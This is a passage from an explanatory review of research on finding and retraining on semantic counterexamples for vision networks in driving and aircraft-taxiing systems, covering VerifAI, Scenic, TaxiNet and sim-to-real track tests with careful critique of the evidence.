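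Steering did make the search faster, whatever the weights mean. The group restricted the sampler to the regions that its analysis had picked out, and 10,000 tries then produced 329 failures, compared with 103 for random sampling. The advantage over Halton sampling, which found 287, was small. (The Halton figure is hard to square with the 92 seconds per counterexample reported earlier, unless each try took much longer.)

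The group also retrained squeezeDet with 250 pictures from the steered search. On the mixed test set, this network had a precision of 0.766 and a recall of 0.881, almost the same as with 750 random counterexamples (0.770 and 0.882). But about 255 random counterexamples also did as well as 750 in the first round of the repeated loop, so this result isn't good evidence that steered pictures are better to learn from.

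### Following the gradient through the renderer

A sampler has to try scenes and see what happens. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, a paper written with Seshia and Jha, calculate which change to the scene would hurt the network most. Their renderer R is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the effect of each scene setting on the loss L. One step of the simplest attack is

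θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α · sign(J(θₖ)ᵀ ∇ₓL),

where θ is the list of scene settings, ∇ₓL is the pixel gradient used in ordinary attacks, and the matrix J records how each pixel changes with each setting. This is the fast gradient sign method applied repeatedly to the scene. The semantic version of an attack by Carlini and Wagner instead looks for a small change of scene that gives some wrong label a higher score than the right one.

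Jain and colleagues rendered 3D models of 12 kinds of object, such as cars, boats and helmets, and let the attacks change the viewing angle and the object's shape. For comparison, they sampled viewing angles up to 0.75 radians (43 degrees) from the original in the wide setting and up to 0.3 radians (17 degrees) in the narrow one. The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16 and of ResNet-50, another standard classifier.

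| Pictures | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.986 | 0.997 |
| Semantic Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.485 | 0.697 |
| Semantic gradient sign attack | 0.529 | 0.468 |
| Semantic gradient descent attack | 0.657 | 0.612 |
| Random sampling, wide | 0.582 | 0.520 |
| Halton sampling, wide | 0.274 | 0.383 |
| Random sampling, narrow | 0.830 | 0.749 |
| Halton sampling, narrow | 0.757 | 0.793 |

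Wide Halton sampling did more damage than any of the gradient attacks on both networks. Jain and colleagues still call sampling inefficient, because their program draws five samples for each picture and keeps the most damaging one. But the attacks also take five steps, each of which requires rendering a picture, classifying it and computing a gradient. The sampler's range of angles wasn't much wider either, since five steps of the gradient sign attack, at 0.15 radians each, also add up to 0.75. The results therefore don't show that gradients find counterexamples with less computation, at least with so few scene settings. Gradients may do better in spaces with many more dimensions, which five samples can hardly cover.

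Jain and colleagues retrained the networks after replacing half of the training pictures with counterexamples. VGG-16's accuracy on the old Carlini-Wagner pictures rose from 0.485 to 0.950, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 0.98. They then ran the attack again on the retrained network, to avoid testing it on another network's mistakes. In this test, which used only 232 pictures, its accuracy was 0.879, compared with 0.483 for the original network. The improvement was somewhat smaller than on the old pictures, but most of it remained.

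ResNet-50 fared worse. After retraining on gradient sign counterexamples, it scored 0.500 against a fresh gradient sign attack, hardly better than the 0.468 in the table. Against a fresh gradient descent attack it scored 0.331, well below the original 0.612. Jain and colleagues did not retrain any network on the sampled pictures, so it is unknown whether the Halton counterexamples would have worked better for training.

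Jain and colleagues also attacked squeezeDet, using a different renderer and simulated street scenes. The detector's mean average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 99.4 on ordinary pictures to 65.9 on counterexamples. Retraining raised the counterexample score to 72.8 but lowered the ordinary score to 84.7. In the 2018 study, retraining had improved the ordinary score. The results may differ because the earlier group added counterexamples to the training set, while Jain and colleagues replaced a quarter of the set with them. People also found the street scenes less realistic, rating them 4.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.4 for the pictures of single objects.

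### Newer tests of the same idea

In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) run a similar loop on real driving data with a much more capable system. They start with a detector trained on nuScenes, a large collection of recordings from cars with six cameras. In each round, they pick the 75 scenes on which the detector does worst and note which kinds of object the detector misses. An AI agent built on a GPT-6 model then edits similar training scenes, for example by adding a motorcycle or rain, and a video generator turns the edited scenes into new training data. Mean average precision rose from 39.8 to 46.0 in three rounds. Regenerating the whole training set without targeting used about twice as many synthetic frames and reached only 41.9.

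Yao and colleagues chose the difficult scenes from the validation set they also used for scoring, so part of the gain may not carry over to other roads. The comparison also has the same weakness as the 2018 study, because the untargeted videos mostly repeat existing scenes while the targeted ones contain new objects. They did try random targets, but reported only the effect on the agent's edits, not on the detector's performance.

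Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, ran the missing control on a different task, outlining camouflaged animals. They sorted real photographs into 75 clusters and added 1,000 synthetic pictures to the training set, either aimed at the clusters where the network was least certain or drawn at random. Over eight training runs each, targeted pictures raised the score by 0.0024 more than random ones on a scale from 0 to 1, less than the 0.0069 needed to distinguish a difference from noise. Using the network's true errors to choose the clusters didn't help either. The test can't exclude a small benefit, but it makes a large one unlikely for this task.

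In *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026) got a similar result on six image datasets, from aquariums to road traffic. They added 50 to 200 synthetic images to 200 real ones. Allocating the synthetic images at random improved mean average precision by 2.9 percentage points on average, while allocating them based on the detector's weak classes improved it by 1.0. Each condition had three training runs, and results differed widely between runs on some datasets, so the order of the two methods could easily change.

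Askari-Hemmat and colleagues provide the best evidence for choosing difficult pictures. They trained classifiers entirely on synthetic pictures and tested them on real photographs. Whenever progress stalled, they used the image generator to produce pictures that the current classifier was uncertain about. With 100 classes, 400,000 pictures chosen this way matched the best result from 3 million untargeted ones. Selecting too strongly for uncertainty lowered accuracy, probably because the most confusing pictures included odd ones that were useless for training.

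Askari-Hemmat and colleagues use the classifier's response to guide the generation of each picture, much as the squeezeDet loop does. The two studies that found no benefit guide generation only by class or cluster, so many of the pictures they add may be easy for the network. That could explain why the results disagree, but so could the amount of data, which differs by a factor of several hundred or more.

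## Whether retraining made whole systems safer

SqueezeDet scored better after retraining, but that doesn't show that a car using it would crash less often. Finding that out requires putting the retrained network back into its system and running the system again. Seshia's group did this with a simulated car that has to stop for cows and with an experimental aircraft taxiing system from Boeing.

### The car that has to stop for cows

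For *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi and colleagues adapted Udacity's driving simulator. The simulated car follows a fixed route and brakes whenever a small neural network labels the camera image "cow" rather than "not cow". They generated 1,000 road images, trained the network on 800 and kept 200 for checking. The network reached 95% accuracy. A falsification search over the obstacle's orientation, sideways position and colour then found scenes in which the car hit the obstacle.

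The group added counterexamples to the training set and retrained the network. It was then about 92% accurate on the validation images, but the car still hit the obstacle, though at a lower speed. The lower speed was apparently due to earlier detection, which gave the car more time to brake. The paper gives no speeds, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

This was a weak test of retraining, because the group probably added very few images. The paper describes them as test images that the original network had misclassified, and an error rate of 5% on 200 images gives about ten. The accuracies it reports on the counterexamples, such as 0.11, 0.67 and 0.89, are all close to multiples of one ninth, which also suggests there were about nine images. Adding them would have enlarged the training set by roughly 1%, compared with at least 8% in the repeated squeezeDet loop. The misclassified images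 also may not have included any of the scenes in which the car crashed.

In a separate experiment, Dreossi and colleagues tried to make training focus on errors that the network makes with high confidence. They used a hinge loss, which for an image with correct label l is

loss = max(0, k + maxᵢ≠ₗ ŷᵢ − ŷₗ),

where ŷᵢ is the network's confidence in label i. With k = 0, the network incurs a loss whenever it is more confident in a wrong label than in the right one. With k = −0.1, it incurs a loss only if the gap is larger than 0.1. Changing k from 0 to −0.1 raised accuracy on the counterexamples from 0.11 to 0.89 and lowered accuracy on the original test set from 0.69 to 0.50.

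These numbers are weak evidence. A network that always gives both labels a confidence of 50% has a log-loss, another measure of error, of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. At k = −0.1 the log-loss was 0.70 on the test set and 0.68 on the counterexamples, so the network was barely more certain than one that always answers 50%. The formula suggests why, since the loss is already zero for k = 0 and every negative k when both confidences are 0.5, which leaves training nothing to correct. Such a network may lean very slightly towards "cow" on every image. It would then be right on half of a balanced test set, and on eight of nine counterexamples if eight of them showed cows. That would produce both 0.50 and 0.89 without any learning. Dreossi and colleagues call the result "very preliminary".

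### VerifAI and Scenic

The taxiing study used two tools that the group had built in the meantime. One was VerifAI, the toolkit by Dreossi and colleagues that also includes the squeezeDet retraining loop. VerifAI automates the search for failures by picking a scene, sending it to a simulator, and computing a robustness value from the recorded run.

In an early demonstration, a simulated car had to change lanes to get around traffic cones and a broken-down car. A network based on squeezeDet estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to start changing lanes 15 metres from them. VerifAI found that the network missed the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange. The simulated car then started changing lanes too late and crashed.

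Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes. A few lines can place one car at random on a road, place another 4 to 10 metres ahead of it, and require that the second car not be in an intersection. Each run of the program produces one such scene. The program therefore defines a probability distribution over scenes, and a system's pass rate estimates its chance of passing on a scene drawn from that distribution. *ScenicRules* (2026) builds a benchmark for self-driving systems on Scenic, and *VAST* (2026) uses Scenic to test the driving software Autoware.

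### Finding out why a plane left the runway

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied both tools to TaxiNet, a Boeing prototype that steers a plane along a runway. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a neural network estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't aim their tests at known gaps in the training data.

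Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In temporal logic this is G(|CTE| ≤ 1.5), where CTE, the cross-track error, is the plane's sideways offset in metres. Many of the tests started the plane up to 8 metres away, which would violate this requirement immediately. For these tests the researchers relaxed it to

F[0,10] G(|CTE| ≤ 1.5).

F[0,10] means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds". The plane has to come within 1.5 metres in that time and stay there until the 30-second run ends.

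The semantic feature space had six dimensions: two coordinates for the plane's starting position, its heading, cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. A Scenic program generated scenes with times between 6 am and 6 pm, rain only under suitable clouds, and the plane somewhere along a 2,000-metre stretch, pointing up to 30 degrees off course. The flight simulator X-Plane rendered the images and simulated the plane's movement.

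Using TaxiNet, the plane met the relaxed requirement in 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The researchers then replaced the network's estimates with the true values and repeated runs that had failed. The plane passed every time, so the network's errors had caused the failures.

At these failure rates, explaining the failures was harder than finding them. VerifAI recorded successful runs as well as failures, so the researchers could plot performance against each scene setting, which they couldn't do with the squeezeDet error tables. TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it, where a second runway crosses the first and hides its markings.

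A third weakness was that TaxiNet did poorly under a clear sky between 2 and 3 pm, although the images were bright and it did very well at noon. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was responsible, they fixed the plane's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon with shadows, and the fluctuations disappeared without them. Because the researchers changed nothing else, this is strong evidence that the shadow was a cause.

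*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports a similar test of another TaxiNet failure. The network confused a painted runway marking with the centreline, and the plane left the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with an artificial patch, the plane completed its path.

### Broad coverage against selected failures

To retrain TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues first generated a new training set with the same Scenic program they had used for testing, taking one image from each scene. The new set was the same size as Boeing's and contained no deliberately selected failures. The table compares this approach with several others.

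| Training images | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, mostly the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random set plus 20% more random scenes | 85% | |
| Random set plus 20% from a learned failure distribution | 82% | |
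| Random set plus 20% intersection scenes | 73% | |

Broad coverage produced most of the gain, since random scenes alone account for 27 of the 31 percentage points between the original network and the best one. Training on Halton scenes also made performance consistent throughout the day and under every type of cloud. But the training and test scenes came from the same program, so these pass rates apply to one simulated runway in the conditions the program describes.

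The one-point difference between random and Halton scenes is too small to mean much with about 4,000 runs. The difference in how often the plane left the runway is too large to be chance variation between runs, but it could still come from luck in training, since the paper reports only one network of each kind.

Neither of these networks could handle the intersection. The researchers raised the share of training scenes that started 1,200 to 1,600 metres along the runway from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 metres from 20% to 35%. The training set stayed the same size, and the share from the rest of the runway fell from 60% to 15%. After retraining, the plane rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than with either of the broad training sets. Fremont and colleagues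 suggest that further progress may need larger training sets.

They also ran the comparison missing from the squeezeDet study, between adding selected scenes and adding random ones. They took the network trained on random scenes, enlarged its training set by 20% with one kind or the other, and trained it for 20 more epochs. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler easily found the weak spots. After around 1,200 runs, it gave about 95% of its probability to the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres and most of the rest to the first 200 metres. Yet adding images from this learned distribution left the pass rate at 82%, while adding random images raised it to 85%. Adding only intersection images lowered it to 73%.

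The paper doesn't establish why training on the selected images worked so badly. One possible reason is that the markings are hidden at the intersection, so training on many such images could teach the network to rely less on the centreline. Another is that a system-level counterexample identifies where a failed run started, but the image that misled the network may have come several seconds later. In that case, retraining would use an image of the starting scene instead of the one that caused the error.

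Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system" and note that TaxiNet was a simple prototype not meant for deployment. They had completed only one round of testing and retraining.

*Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) describes a way to choose training data by its effect on the whole system, in this case a drone that uses a neural network to find its landing pad. After each retraining, the drone attempts simulated landings, and a statistical model uses the successes and failures to choose the settings for the next round of augmentation and retraining. The method favours data that lead to more successful landings, whether or not the current network gets those images wrong.

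### From simulation to a test track

All the TaxiNet results come from a flight simulator. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing has since demonstrated a machine-learning taxiing system on a real Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. Boeing (2025) says pilots would constantly monitor such a system, as they do an autopilot.

The Berkeley group had meanwhile used a real car to test whether failures found in simulation also happen in the real world. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues worked with a regional branch of the American Automobile Association and with LG Electronics. They made a detailed digital copy of part of a test site in Concord, California, and used a Lincoln running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In the test scenario, the car turns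 right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on.

The researchers varied how long the pedestrian waited before starting, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The specification required the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian at all times, measured from the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres behind its front bumper. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% violated it. The team chose seven cases to test on the track, including three "marginal" ones that were safe but had similar settings to unsafe ones. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

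| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track results therefore matched the simulator's in 62.5% of the runs of unsafe cases and 93.3% of the runs of safe ones. In one unsafe run, the car hit the dummy. If all 23 runs were independent, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided less than 1% of the time, so the simulator was useful for choosing dangerous tests. But the eight runs of unsafe cases repeated only two cases, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The team also picked the safe cases by hand, so 93.3% doesn't estimate how often a randomly chosen safe simulation would be safe on the track.

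Individual distances in simulation and on the track matched poorly. In one marginal case, the simulated car came no closer than 4.78 metres to the pedestrian, while the real car's closest distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres over five runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To reduce this source of error, the researchers simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the timings measured on the track. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths still differed by the equivalent of 5 to 11 metres or seconds. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

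They also looked for the cause of each of the six unsafe runs and attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In the fifth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The sixth, which was the run with the collision, was a perception failure in which Apollo didn't detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Retraining the perception network might have prevented the collision but would probably have done little for the other five. The team didn't retrain anything, so the study can't show whether an improvement in simulation would carry over to the track.

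Later work on learned simulators, known as world models, offers mixed evidence on whether results in simulation carry over to real systems. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds that good performance in simulation often does not predict success on real robots. But Akinwande and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ward and colleagues in which failures found in world models did transfer to real systems.

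### Looking for the same scene in real recordings

Track tests take a lot of labor. At the Concord site, about eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario and another half day to do around 25 runs. The group's alternative was to search existing recordings from real cars for scenes like the simulated failure and run the network on them.

Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, did this for single images. Their algorithm reads an image's labels, which give each object's position, heading and type, and checks whether a given Scenic program could have generated that arrangement. They tried five scenarios on 700 images from nuScenes. The algorithm found every image that three human searchers had agreed on, and some they had missed. It also returned eight wrong images for one scenario because of errors in the labels,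 such as a pedestrian on the pavement who was labelled as being in the intersection.

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to behaviour over time. Suppose that in a Scenic program a car follows its lane until it is within some distance of a stationary car, chosen at random between 1 and 15 metres, and then changes lanes. At 20 metres the car must still be following its lane. At 10 metres either behaviour is possible, because the threshold may be above or below 10. At each moment, the algorithm tracks every behaviour the program allows and rules out those that contradict the labels. A clip matches if at least one possibility remains for every object throughout a period whose length the user chooses. Kim and colleagues proved that, if the labels are correct, the algorithm finds a match exactly when one exists.

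On 20 short clips covering four scenarios, the algorithm was right about 16. Its errors again came from the labels, which a separate neural network had produced. In one clip, they had a car switching between a left and a right turn. Two general-purpose AI models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were right about 12 and 9 clips respectively, but they also had to identify the objects involved, and current models are much stronger. The algorithm becomes slow in crowded scenes because it may have to try every way of pairing the objects in the program with those in the recording. With eight objects there can be 40,320 pairings, and the search exceeded its ten-second limit.

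The 2025 study tested only whether the algorithm finds the right clips. Kim and colleagues did not run a perception network on the clips, so they didn't check whether any simulated failure also occurs with real images. The method also ignores scene settings that the labels don't record. The nuScenes labels used in 2021 don't include colour, for example, so a search for VerifAI's orange car behind traffic cones would return cars of every colour. Testing a network on a recording can show that it misses the cones, but not whether the car would then crash, because the recorded car has already driven past them.
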